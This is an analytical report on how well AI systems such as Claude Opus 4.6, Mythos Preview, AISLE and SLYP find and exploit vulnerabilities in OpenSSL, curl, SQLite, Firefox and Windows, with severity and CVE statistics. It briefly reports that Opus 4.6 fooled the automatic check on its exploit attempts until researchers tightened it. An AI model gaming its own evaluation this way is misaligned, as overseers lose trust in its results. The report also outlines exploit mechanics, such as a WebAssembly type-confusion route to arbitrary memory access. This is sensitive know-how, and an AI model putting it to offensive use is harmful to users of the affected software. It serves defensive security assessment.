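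The one high-severity flaw is in the code that reads CMS, a format for encrypted and signed messages such as secure email. Some ciphers need a starting value, which the sender includes in the message. OpenSSL copied this value into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length, so an attacker could send an overlong value and overwrite the memory next to the buffer. OpenSSL copied the value before checking that the message was genuine, so the attacker needed no key.

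OpenSSL's credits name AISLE's researchers rather than its software, so they don't show how much of the work people did. People outside AISLE share the credit for six of the 23 bugs, and one of the crashes has eight named finders. Others were therefore able to find some of these bugs by 2026, though they may also have used AI. The count omits six flaws that, according to AISLE, OpenSSL fixed before they reached a release.

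### How OpenSSL decides on a rating

OpenSSL does not use CVSS because, according to its *Security Policy*, CVSS does not properly reflect how broadly people use the library or fully account for how likely a flaw is to affect a given configuration. OpenSSL lowers its rating when few installations meet the conditions for an attack. One of AISLE's low-severity findings is a use-after-free that could in principle let an attacker run code, but only if the victim's program has unusual settings and connects to a server with an unusual mix of records. Another low-severity flaw, which Alex Gaynor of the AI company Anthropic reported, could let an attacker recover a victim's private key, but OpenSSL considered the number of exposed systems small.

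CVSS scores can differ from OpenSSL's own severity ratings for the same bugs. ALT Linux's *ALT-PU-2026-11342-4* (2026), a list of the flaws that the Linux distribution fixed in an update, gives 9.8 (critical) to what appears to be the CMS overflow and 5.9 (medium) to AISLE's finding about excessive memory use. OpenSSL rated them one level lower, as high and low respectively, so comparing its ratings with the CVSS scores of WordPress plugins would make AISLE's findings look less severe than they are.

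### What earlier review does to severity

Reviewers are more likely to remove a severe flaw in code that thousands of programs run every day than a crash in a rarely used option, which can survive for decades.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a program starts with 20 severe bugs and 80 minor ones, and that years of review remove 90% of the severe bugs but only half of the minor ones. Two severe and 40 minor bugs remain. An AI system that detects 40% of each kind would then find about one severe bug and 16 minor ones, so about 5% of its findings would be severe. Before any review, 20% of the same system's findings would have been severe.

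OpenSSL's records are consistent with this. Between September 2025 and November 2026, OpenSSL added 48 vulnerabilities to its list for version 3.5 that AISLE had no part in finding. It rated 79% of them low, compared with 80% of AISLE's 20 on the same list. The low ratings therefore seem to reflect OpenSSL's code and rules more than any weakness of AISLE's system. Many of the other finders probably used AI, so this is not a purely human baseline. *Address some of the issues with the security policy* (Mráz, 2026) also records a slight change to the rules during the period.

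The age of the code seems to matter too. Twelve of AISLE's 23 flaws also affect version 1.1.1 or earlier, and OpenSSL rated one of those above low. It rated four of the 11 flaws in newer code above low, including the CMS overflow. We would expect this gap if review removes severe bugs over time, but with so few bugs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in eight.

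However, review had not removed all the severe bugs from the old code. In April 2026 Thai Duong of the security company Calif, working with Anthropic and its Claude model, reported a use-after-free in OpenSSL's handling of signed messages. If one field of the message was empty, OpenSSL could free an object that belonged to the application, which would then keep using it. OpenSSL rated the flaw high severity, and it affects every version back to at least 1.0.2, from 2015. In September OpenSSL published another high-severity flaw that affects every version back to at least 1.0.2, which Laurent Gaffie had found in its code for DTLS, a protocol for encrypting connections.

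These two cases count against AISLE's system. OpenSSL has published three high-severity flaws in version 3.5 since AISLE began its search, and AISLE is credited with only one. AISLE was still reporting OpenSSL bugs in March 2026, a month before Duong's report. A lack of severe bugs therefore can't fully explain why AISLE found so few of them.

### From invalid reports to real ones at curl

The first AI-generated reports on curl were mostly plausible descriptions of bugs that did not exist, and the maintainers had to check them. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, estimated in July 2025 that such "AI slop" made up about 20% of submissions, and that only about 5% of all submissions that year had described real vulnerabilities. The project later closed its bug bounty. These reports are weak evidence about what AI could do, because anyone could submit a chatbot's answer without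 checking it.

The reports improved sharply around March 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, writes that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and that their quality was "way higher than ever before". He says researchers now use AI extensively. By late May curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, a record for the project. But no vulnerability found in the previous few years was rated above medium, and curl had last published a high-severity one in October 2023.

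The project has also had AI tools scan its code directly. Over eight to ten months, tools including AISLE's, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security led to 200 to 300 bug fixes. Stenberg thinks a dozen or more of the bugs became CVEs, which would be around 5% of the fixes. His *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports a similar result from another AI scan. Of its 45 findings, 41 identified real problems, but he calls their severity "trivial" and says that users had never run into bugs of this kind.

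In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws to release publicly. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes what happened when someone with access ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code. The model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one, which it rated low severity. Of the other four, three were behaviour that curl already documented and one was an ordinary bug. The model also reported about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with barely any false positives. It found no memory-safety vulnerabilities.

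Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", though he noted that earlier AI tools had already removed many of the easier bugs, which makes a direct comparison unfair to Mythos. But the code still had more vulnerabilities. By late May, curl had confirmed twelve for its June release. Mythos's finding was due for the same release, so other people had reported at least eleven of the twelve. The developers may have fixed a few of those before the scan on 6 May, or introduced them afterwards, but the scan probably missed several, perhaps most, and a longer search might have found more.

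curl's ratings, like OpenSSL's, take account of more than the possible harm. In the discussion that led to curl's *SECURITY-PROCESS.md*, a contributor argued that severity should also depend on how likely a problem is and how hard it is to trigger. As with CVSS, a low rating doesn't mean that the bug was easy to find.

### Big Sleep and SQLite

Big Sleep is an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. In November 2024 Google announced that the agent had found a stack buffer underflow in SQLite. In this type of error, a program writes to memory just before the start of a buffer. The researchers had given the agent a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that the change hadn't fixed.

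SQLite uses the column number −1 to refer to a row's own identifier. One function mistakenly used this value as a position in a list, so it wrote to the memory before the list. SQLite's developers fixed the bug on the day Google reported it, before it reached an official release. The project's usual fuzzing had missed it, partly because the fuzzers did not include the optional extension that contained it. Google's researchers then ran a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time without finding it, though they thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. The bug was in new code that fewer people had examined than the rest of SQLite.

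In July 2025, Google announced CVE-2025-6965, an SQLite flaw that only attackers had known about. Google's threat-intelligence staff had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use the flaw, and Big Sleep used those clues to find it. A query with too many aggregate terms, such as sums and counts, could make SQLite corrupt its memory. Google called the flaw critical, although its CVSS score of 7.2 is in the "high" range, one level below critical.

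If Google is right, an AI agent found a bug in heavily reviewed code that attackers considered worth using. Unlike an ordinary search, this one started with information that a usable flaw existed and some indication of where to look. Google did not name the attackers or release its evidence, so outsiders can't tell how specific the clues were. To exploit either SQLite flaw, an attacker must make the database run a query of their choice, which many applications never allow.

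### What a low-severity bug is worth to an attacker

A bug can be very hard to find and still be useless to an attacker. OpenSSL describes its moderate and low-severity issues as unlikely to be exploitable, limited in impact, or both. It mentions possible code execution in its advisories for only five of AISLE's 23 findings. In four of those five, the attack depends on a feature or file type that applications seldom use or that OpenSSL disables by default.

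Most of the others can at worst crash a program or use up its memory. One of the pointer errors only lets an attacker make OpenSSL read from the first 256 memory addresses. Most modern operating systems leave those addresses unmapped, so the program crashes. This can take a service offline, but it does not give the attacker access to the system.

Finding more bugs that only crash a program doesn't give an attacker a way to control it, because an exploit chain needs bugs with different effects. Bugs that require unusual conditions are also much harder to combine. If two flaws each require a setting that 1% of installations use, and the settings are unrelated, a chain of the two works on one installation in 10,000.

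Some low-rated bugs may still be useful to attackers. One of AISLE's findings lets an attacker write a single zero byte in front of a buffer, and exploit writers have turned errors that small into code execution in other software. Writing such an exploit takes a different skill from finding the bug, and AISLE's reports to OpenSSL provide little evidence of that skill. For example, AISLE found that the time OpenSSL takes to create a certain type of signature could reveal the private key. The researcher measured the timing difference but did not try to recover a key over a network.

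Like WordPress core, OpenSSL and curl are only half hardened. Bugs in them are scarce, but both are mainly libraries, so the defences around a bug depend on the program that uses the library. For example, the CMS overflow might give an attacker control of an old appliance with no memory protections, but only crash an up-to-date mail program that has those protections.

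## Firefox and Windows: products built to resist exploitation

Unlike OpenSSL and curl, Firefox and Windows have their own sandboxes and memory protections, which are meant to stop one bug from giving an attacker the whole machine. Security specialists have also searched both for many years. If AI systems found bugs only in soft targets, they should have found few in either product.

A headline saying that an AI "hacked Firefox" could refer to any of four achievements. Finding a bug means identifying an error in the code that may affect security. Triggering it means producing an input that makes the error happen, usually causing a visible crash. Exploiting it means using the error to do something useful to an attacker, such as running their own code, which is much harder with the product's normal defences on. Completing a chain means combining exploits to get all the way from, say, a web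 page to control of the computer. Most published results are about finding and triggering bugs.

### What Claude found in Firefox

Anthropic began testing Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model than Mythos Preview, on Firefox in early 2026. The model could reproduce many old Firefox vulnerabilities, but some of them might have been in its training data, so Anthropic had it search the current version for new ones. After twenty minutes of searching the JavaScript engine, which runs the scripts in web pages, the model reported a use-after-free. By the time Anthropic's researchers had checked and submitted that bug, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the engine. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then asked Anthropic to send the rest in bulk. Within two weeks the model had scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files, and Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 reports.

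Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that all 112 reports were true positives, which they credit to AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors as a program runs. The tool can confirm that an error is real but not that it matters for security, and only 22 of the 112 reports became Firefox vulnerabilities. Those 22 were still a large share of the 52 Firefox vulnerabilities that The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude AI uncovers over 100 security vulnerabilities in Firefox* reports for February.

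Mozilla then built its own system, described in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Engineers pick a file using their own judgement and some automated signals, then start an agent on a temporary virtual machine. They essentially tell the agent that the file contains a bug and ask it to find the bug and build a test case. The agent can run its test cases, so it can discard any suspected bug it can't reproduce. In Mozilla's earlier experiments, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code, and they raised too many false alarms to use at scale. Mozilla gives no false-positive rate for the new system.

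Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. The table compares Mozilla's ratings of these bugs with its ratings of the 22 that Opus 4.6 found. The ratings for the Opus 4.6 bugs come from Vulners' *Anthropic Finds 22 Firefox Vulnerabilities Using Claude Opus 4.6 AI Model*.

| Mozilla's rating | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| High | 14 (64%) | 180 (66%) |
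| Moderate | 7 (32%) | 80 (30%) |
| Low | 1 (5%) | 11 (4%) |
| Total | 22 | 271 |

The lack of critical bugs means little, because Mozilla reserves that rating for high-severity flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to use. For either rating, normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, must be enough to trigger the bug. Mozilla rates a bug moderate if it needs unusual and complicated steps from the victim.

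Two-thirds of the Firefox bugs were high severity, while OpenSSL rated 78% of AISLE's findings low. Much of this gap probably comes from the rating rules. OpenSSL considers how few installations a bug affects, whereas Mozilla generally rates a bug high if AddressSanitizer reports a symptom such as a use-after-free. Mozilla assumes that a determined attacker could exploit such a bug, and rarely builds an exploit to check. So an attacker might be able to use the 180 high-severity bugs, but the number that would work in a real attack could be much smaller.

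Mozilla has not broken the 271 bugs down by class, but it has published twelve reports from its recent AI-assisted work. At least five of these describe use-after-free errors, and none resembles the cross-site scripting that dominated the HackerOne figures. One bug had been in the code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents, for 20 years. Another, which fuzzers had missed for years, could be triggered by a short test page containing a table of more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a 16-bit number.

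These results contradict the sceptics' premise about targets, at least for finding and triggering bugs. Firefox meets both parts of the definition of a hardened target. Its own developers rated the bugs, and they had to fix them and had no obvious reason to inflate the number of flaws. Mozilla did work with Anthropic on the project, and some of its language is promotional. For example, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* states that a single bug of this kind would have been "red-alert" in 2025, although Mozilla was fixing 20 to 30 security bugs a month that year.

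Firefox was a hard target for older tools, even though it had 271 undiscovered bugs, because other methods running at the same time found far fewer. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April. Its AI system found about 345 of them, including some with models other than Mythos Preview. Conventional methods such as fuzzing found roughly 37, and outsiders, some of whom may have used AI, reported 41. When judging what the new tool can do, the relevant measure of hardness is how difficult the bugs were to find with the older ones.

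The same model found only one vulnerability in curl, compared with 271 in Firefox. Firefox is much larger and accepts many more kinds of untrusted input, so there are more places where bugs can remain. The gap is mostly due to differences between the two programs, and neither count alone measures the model's skill.

Access to source code helped with both Firefox and curl, which are open source. Attackers can read the same code, so this gave the model no advantage over them. Mozilla's engineers also had their own fuzzing systems and deep knowledge of the browser, and an attacker would need substitutes for both. But Mozilla says that its first prompts were simple and that other developers can start the same way.

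### What the bugs could do on their own

Mozilla says a single high-severity bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox. The twelve published reports give some idea of what an attacker would need from other bugs to compromise Firefox with each one.

| Where the attack starts | Reports | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A web page, against the sandboxed process that displays it | 6 | A way out of the sandbox |
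| A sandboxed process that the attacker already controls | 4 | A separate bug to take control of that process |
| A third-party library inside its own small sandbox | 1 | A bug in the library |
| A malicious DNS server, which translates site names into addresses | 1 | Other bugs, since this one only leaks memory |

None of the twelve bugs could be used alone to take over a computer. The same is probably true of nearly all the 271, although Mozilla calls its selection somewhat arbitrary, so the proportions in the full set could be quite different.

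The four reports in the second row may matter most. When Mozilla's agent looks for a sandbox escape, it is allowed to rewrite any part of Firefox that runs inside the sandbox, which simulates an attacker who has already broken in there. This is a standard assumption, and Mozilla's bounty programme has similar rules for people. Fuzzers are bad at finding these bugs, and Mozilla says AI analysis covers this part of the browser much more thoroughly. But one of the four bugs only lets a compromised process send a wallpaper image to the privileged part of the browser, which would be dangerous only if the image decoder also had a bug, and nobody has found one.

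Some of Firefox's defences held against the AI agents. Human researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering, in the privileged process, with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit behaviour. Mozilla responded by freezing the prototypes so that nothing could alter them, rather than fixing each case separately. Its logs record many failed attempts by the agents to use this route. A count of bugs leaves out such failures, so it gives a one-sided picture of how the agents did against the browser.

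Mozilla also said that Mythos Preview was "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. Mozilla reported finding no category or complexity of bug that people can find and the model can't, and seeing no bug that an elite researcher could not have found. Its opinion deserves some weight because it has years of such researchers' reports to compare with, but the comparison covers only finding bugs. Mozilla did not test the model's ability to write exploits, which elite researchers also do.

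### From a crash to an exploit

In *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the bugs the model had found in Firefox and asked it to exploit them. The target was a stripped-down version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, running outside the browser and without the sandbox. To succeed, the exploit had to read a secret file on another machine and copy its contents to a new file, which the engine should never allow a script to do. The model found ways to fool the automatic check, so the researchers tightened it several times.

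Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in about 350 attempts, which cost around $4,000 in total. The researchers varied their hints to give it the best chance. Five other Claude models failed.

One of the successful exploits used a flaw in how Firefox handles WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code in a web page. WebAssembly modules can call each other's functions, and Firefox normally checks that both modules use the same type for each value passed, such as a number or a reference to an object. For functions wrapped in a particular way, a shortcut removed the wrapper and skipped this check. One module could therefore pass a number that the other would treat as the memory address of an object.

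The model's original test case had sent the number 4, and the engine crashed when it tried to read address 4. This meant the model could choose the address. It built one function that revealed where an object was in memory and another that made the engine accept any address as an object. With a variation on the same trick, it could read and write anywhere in memory, and from there run its own code.

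This was real exploit development, but the bug made it unusually easy. It gave the model direct control over an address, so the model didn't need to arrange the program's memory carefully or find a second bug to get around other protections. Ben Asher and colleagues say that the crash did "95% of the work" and that the exploit would not have escaped a real browser's sandbox.

Mythos Preview did far better. Carlini and colleagues report that when they repeated the experiment, it produced working exploits 181 times and got only as far as controlling the processor's registers another 29 times. The test used 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, according to *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for the model. According to *Section 3*, from the same notes, the model had five attempts at each group, or 250 in total, so its success rate was 72%. The test again ran without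 the process sandbox.

The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, several of which could have exploited the same bug, so it doesn't measure how many different bugs Mythos Preview could exploit. The test does show that the model could regularly turn crashes into working exploits, which Opus 4.6 could not. The models have since improved, and Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on most of its cyber tests, including this one.

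Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, provides better evidence on defences. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known V8 bugs and leaves on one important defence, the V8 sandbox. The sandbox isolates the memory that holds a page's JavaScript objects, so that a bug in the engine can't easily affect anything else. Mythos Preview ran its own code despite this defence on 21 of the 41 bugs, and none of the other models that Anthropic ran did so on any of them. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Bugcrowd designed the test and checked Anthropic's results.

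In this test the model received both the vulnerable program and the patch, so it did not have to find the vulnerability. Success also gave it control of only the equivalent of one browser tab, because the V8 sandbox is separate from the process sandbox around the whole tab. Still, the model exploited the program with a modern defence on, and outsiders confirmed it. This result is the clearest sign that Opus 4.6's failure in February was a limit of that model and not of AI systems generally.

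### Flaws in Windows services and drivers

Windows is harder to search in one respect, because Microsoft does not publish its source code. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) describe SLYP, an agent they built to look for bugs in compiled commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) software instead. They report 39 zero-days (previously unreported flaws). Eight were in the kernel and its drivers, and 31 were in services that use COM or RPC, two ways for Windows programs to call each other.

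COM, the Component Object Model, lets a program with few privileges call functions in a more privileged service. Many of these services handle several requests at once, which can cause bugs if two requests change the same object. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a known bug in a printing service. One of its functions frees an old block of memory, reserves a new one and copies data into it. If a second request frees the new block just before the first request copies its data, the first request writes into freed memory, which is a use-after-free in a process with more privileges than the attacker.

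SLYP looks for bugs using a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something closer to source code, and tools that trace which functions call each other. Microsoft's public debugging files supply some of the missing names. SLYP then writes a small program to trigger each suspected bug on a running copy of Windows 11. It revises the program until a debugger records a crash in the right place, or until it gives up.

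The researchers turned on page heap, a debugging option that makes a program crash as soon as it misuses freed memory. On an ordinary computer, the same error might go unnoticed. Such a crash proves that the bug is real and that an attacker with the stated access can reach it, but not that the attacker could control what happens next, which is the hard part of exploiting a race between two requests.

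### How the researchers chose the Windows targets

Lee and colleagues tested SLYP on 20 COM objects from ten Windows services. They prioritized unexplored services that low-privilege programs could reach, to avoid rediscovering bugs Microsoft had already fixed. This is a sensible way to find new bugs, but it selects for less-reviewed parts of Windows, which, like the Samsung image library, can be fairly soft targets within a hard product.

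Each of the 20 objects contained at least one bug found by SLYP or by other researchers. Either such bugs are very common in these services, or the test was built around services already known to contain some. Either way, the test would be a poor guide to how often SLYP finds a bug in an average part of Windows.

On these objects, SLYP identified all 64 functions known to be vulnerable, with as few as two false positives. OpenAI's Codex found 61 and Anthropic's Claude Code found 49, each with only basic tools for reading compiled code. A conventional analysis program found at most 35, with 216 false positives. SLYP's perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the list of 64 consists of bugs that the three AI agents found plus some earlier reports by other people, so a bug that everybody missed would not count against it. The researchers also used the best of three runs for each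 object.

Triggering the bugs was harder than finding them. SLYP produced a verified crash in 27 of 40 cases with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 23 with GPT-5.4. Codex and Claude Code produced none with their basic tools, but 22 and 26 respectively when given SLYP's tools. Much of their apparent inability came from missing tools, since an agent that can't run its test program can't find out why it failed.

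The eight kernel findings are better evidence about hard targets. SLYP found them with the same tools and new instructions, in four components that include the core of Windows. Someone else had already reported one of them, so other people were searching at least some of this code.

The lack of source code seems to have been a smaller obstacle than one might expect, and results from Android are consistent with this. In *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), five agents attacked 13 Android apps. They succeeded in 28.8% of cases when they had only the compiled app, with its names scrambled, and in 32.8% when they also had the source. However, all 13 apps are open source, so the models may have seen some of the code in training, which is much less likely for Windows.

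### What access the Windows bugs require

All 39 of SLYP's findings require the attacker to already be running a program on the victim's computer. The table shows the attacker's starting access and the access each bug might provide, using the levels that Lee and colleagues list.

| Attacker starts with | Could gain | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| A program with low privileges | An ordinary user's rights | 22 |
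| A program with low privileges | Full control of the system | 5 |
| An ordinary user's program | Full control of the system | 9 |
| A program in a sandbox | Full control of the system | 3 |

More than half of the bugs would give an attacker no more than the rights of an ordinary program, and none would let an outsider break into a computer over a network. They are useful later in an attack, after the attacker has gained a foothold some other way.

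All 39 are memory corruption bugs, mostly use-after-free errors, so their class doesn't match the sceptics' description. Lee and colleagues give no severity ratings, but the CVSS formula limits how high such bugs can score. A race condition that requires an ordinary local account and gives the attacker complete control scores 7.0 under version 3.1, or 7.8 if the race is easy to win. Both scores are rated high rather than critical. Critical flaws in obscure WordPress plugins therefore score higher, although few people would say the plugins were harder to search.

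Microsoft assigned CVEs to 23 of the findings and confirmed most of the others without assigning one. It paid $203,000 in bounties, or about $5,200 per finding, compared with $1,851 for the best-paid class in the HackerOne figures above. The higher payments are some evidence that the bugs were harder to find, but Microsoft may also pay more because a Windows flaw affects over a billion devices. It paid for bugs that crash a service under a debugger, so the payments are not evidence that the bugs would work in an attack.

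Microsoft unveiled MDASH, its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, in May 2026. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) mentions it alongside a steep rise in the number of flaws Microsoft fixes each month, from a record 206 in June to 622 in July. MDASH may account for part of the increase, but the monthly totals do not separate its findings from everyone else's, or Windows bugs from those in other Microsoft products. They also do not show how many of the bugs had been exploited, so they add little to what SLYP shows about Windows.

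### How far each system got

The table sets the results against the four achievements. "Defences on" means that at least one modern protection against exploitation was active.

| System and target | Found new bugs | Triggered them | Exploited with defences on | Completed a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Firefox | Yes, 22 vulnerabilities confirmed by Mozilla | Yes | No, two exploits without the sandbox | No |
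| Mythos Preview, Firefox | Yes, 271 bugs confirmed by Mozilla | Yes | Not in the published test, which had no process sandbox | Not shown for Firefox |
| Mythos Preview, V8 | Not tested | Yes | Yes, 21 of 41 known bugs with the V8 sandbox on | No |
| SLYP, Windows | Yes, 39 reported to Microsoft | Yes, under a debugger | Not attempted | Not attempted |

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic do claim a complete chain, in which Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities in a web browser and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. This would be the strongest evidence in the record against the sceptics, since it covers all four achievements on the kind of target they consider out of reach. But the account omits the browser's name and the number of failed attempts.

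Anthropic had good reason to withhold details, because over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. For some of them it published a cryptographic hash, which lets readers check later that a document existed on a given date but doesn't prove that an exploit worked. The V8 results, which outsiders checked, make the claim plausible, but for the full chain readers have only the word of Anthropic, which sells the model.

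Carlini and colleagues also report mixed results on operating systems other than Windows. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for a file-sharing server in FreeBSD that gave an outsider full control without logging in. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, the worst of which could only crash the machine. An attacker could trigger that 27-year-old flaw by sending a network acknowledgement with an impossible position number, which made the system delete the last entry in a list and then try to attach a new entry to it.

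Mythos Preview, the strongest published system of early 2026, also failed at least once to build a working exploit for a serious bug that it had found and triggered in a hard target, a virtual machine monitor. Cloud providers use this software to keep their customers' systems apart, and the bug let one customer's system write to the host's memory.

A criminal could use different AI systems for different parts of an attack. The browser sandbox escapes that Google examined in 2025 all went through the operating system or hardware, and SLYP's three sandbox-to-system bugs are in Windows at the operating-system level. A bug like these might complete an exploit chain if paired with a working exploit for a browser's JavaScript engine. Nobody has reported trying this with SLYP's findings. An attacker would first have to turn a debugger crash into a reliable exploit, and the browser's sandbox may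 block all access to the vulnerable driver.

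## Published vulnerabilities credited to AI

Firefox, Windows and OpenSSL are single products that researchers chose to test. CVE records give a wider view because they cover published flaws in all kinds of software. In 2026 three companies compared the CVEs credited to AI with the rest. Their results differ greatly from the bounty platforms' figures. XSS made up 78% of the autonomous agents' valid reports on HackerOne, but in one of the three analyses all injection flaws, including XSS, made up only about 4%.

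### Who counted what

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) compared flaws from January to August 2026 that Google considered likely AI discoveries with CVEs it did not attribute to AI. Google rated them on its own risk scale rather than CVSS.

The security company Securin had published a smaller comparison in July, *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026). Verma compared CVEs publicly attributed to AI (186 in one place in the article, 185 in others) with a baseline of all 40,323 CVEs of 2026 to that point, and with the 1,654 of those that had a public exploit. The comparison covered vulnerability classes and exploitation but not severity.

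VulnCheck had the largest sample of flaws credited to AI, at 1,061. Garrity merged a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which tracks AI-assisted discoveries, with his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic. He then checked how many were in VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

All three samples depend on somebody having said that AI was involved. They also mix flaws an agent found alone with flaws a person found with AI help, so they are better evidence about AI-assisted research than about autonomous agents.

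### Fewer low-risk flaws, but hardly more high-risk ones

| Google's measure | Likely found by AI | Other CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| Can lead to RCE | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| High risk | 3–4% | 3–4% |

Help Net Security reports the first three rows. Subtracting the low and medium shares from 100% leaves 3% in each group. IlSoftware.it gives the high-risk shares as 3% and 4%, apparently with the larger figure for AI, but rounding could explain the difference. Google's AI-found flaws were therefore much less likely than the others to be trivial, but about as likely to be in the most dangerous category.

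RCE is twice as common among the AI-found flaws but high risk is not, probably because of how Google defines high risk. Under the definition that Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes from the GTIG analyst Kelli Vanderlee, a high-risk flaw has a direct impact on security, and attackers can exploit it reliably, usually on a wide scale, without overcoming any major obstacle. At least 46% of the AI-found flaws could lead to RCE but did not meet this standard. A memory error in a program with strong defences would probably be one of them. Strong defences can therefore lower a flaw's rating, as they can under CVSS.

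Automated CVE assignment can also inflate the baseline with minor bugs, but this explains little of the gap. Google counted about 5,000 CVEs in the Linux kernel between January 2025 and August 2026 and, according to IlSoftware.it, saw attackers use none of them as zero-days. Google's figures imply about 61,000 disclosures in the first eight months of 2026. Even if all 5,000 kernel flaws fell in that period and Google rated every one low-risk, removing them would only reduce the low-risk share from 69% to about 66%.

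### Memory corruption in place of XSS

Verma's article contains two sets of percentages for the same comparison, one in the opening summary and one further down.

| Class | AI-credited | With a public exploit | All 2026 CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption, summary | 50.1% | 9.8% | 18.4% |
| Memory corruption, main text | 57.7% | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| Injection, summary | 4.2% | 31.0% | 23.0% |
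| Injection, main text | 3.8% | 24.3% | 20.1% |

These are shares of CWE labels rather than of CVEs, since one CVE can have several labels. Verma does not explain why the two sets differ. According to the article's subtitle, memory corruption is six times rarer among exploited flaws, which matches only the second set. In both sets, memory corruption is roughly three times as common among AI-credited CVEs as in the baseline, and injection is less than a fifth as common.

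The sceptics' premise about vulnerability class is therefore wrong for these findings. Their premise about severity has only slightly more support, since 39% of the AI-found flaws in Google's sample were low risk. Neither analysis measured how well defended the affected software was.

### Why the bounty profile reverses

Google says the distribution "largely likely reflects how research programs scope and deploy these systems". According to TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026), researchers direct the AI at critical infrastructure, privilege boundaries, core libraries and runtime environments. Much of this software is in C or C++, whereas XBOW's agent worked on websites in 2025, where memory corruption is rare.

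Validation probably has the same effect. AddressSanitizer makes memory errors in C code easy to confirm, and a browser does the same for XSS on a website. In each setting, a program can check the most common class without human help, so neither profile shows which bugs the models are best at noticing.

ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) explains that cloud and online-software companies routinely fix flaws that AI finds in their services without requesting a CVE. They mostly reserve CVEs for software that customers install. Some flaws in online services do get CVEs, such as the one XBOW found in Microsoft's pricing service, but an XSS on a retailer's website normally won't.

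Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system finds 90 XSS flaws on companies' websites and reports them through HackerOne. It also finds 30 memory errors in open-source libraries and reports them to the maintainers. If 2% of the website flaws and 90% of the library flaws get CVEs, the system's HackerOne record will be all XSS, but about 93% of its CVEs will be for memory errors.

Missing credits may matter even more, because CVE records have no standard field for AI involvement and many credits name only a person or a company. Wordfence's PRISM, for example, had found 202 flaws in WordPress code by late July, and 72% of a sample of 57 were XSS or SQL injection. Securin's set can include few of these flaws, since only about 4% of its labels are for injection. If all 202 had CVEs and the same mix of classes as the sample, adding them to Securin's 185 would raise the injection share to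 about 40% and cut memory corruption to between 24% and 28%. Securin's percentages therefore describe publicised AI discoveries well but may be a poor guide to AI discoveries overall.

Missing credits also affect the baseline. Any AI-found flaw that isn't credited to AI is counted among the "other" CVEs, so those CVEs are not a record of unaided human research.

### Do attackers exploit AI-credited flaws more often?

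Garrity concluded that attackers exploit AI-credited flaws about as often as any others, but Verma concluded that such flaws are over four times as likely as other flaws to be in Securin's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

| | AI-credited flaws exploited | Baseline | What the baseline counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 14 of 1,061 (1.3%) | 1.4% | Exploited flaws of any age added in the first half of 2026, divided by CVEs published in that half-year |
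| Securin | 4 of 185 (2.2%) | 208 of 40,323 (0.52%) | 2026 CVEs in Securin's catalogue |
| Google | – | 0.23% | 2026 disclosures that Google saw attackers exploit |

The two figures for AI-credited flaws are roughly consistent, and most of the difference is between the baselines. If VulnCheck's 1.3% is the true rate, a sample of 185 will contain 2.4 exploited flaws on average, and four or more nearly one time in four.

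VulnCheck's baseline is high because 148 of its 495 exploited flaws first showed evidence of exploitation more than a year after publication. A flaw that an AI system found in spring 2026 cannot be in that group yet. The ratio of 1.4% implies about 35,400 new CVEs in the half-year, so leaving out the 148 reduces the baseline to about 1%. According to Garrity's full report, 191 of the 495 had evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication. Counting only those gives about 0.5%, close to Securin's figure. The fairest baseline is probably between 0.5% and 1%. If most of the 1,061 flaws are recent, they were about 1.3 to 2.4 times as likely as other new flaws to attract attackers, a modest excess that does not show up in Garrity's comparison.

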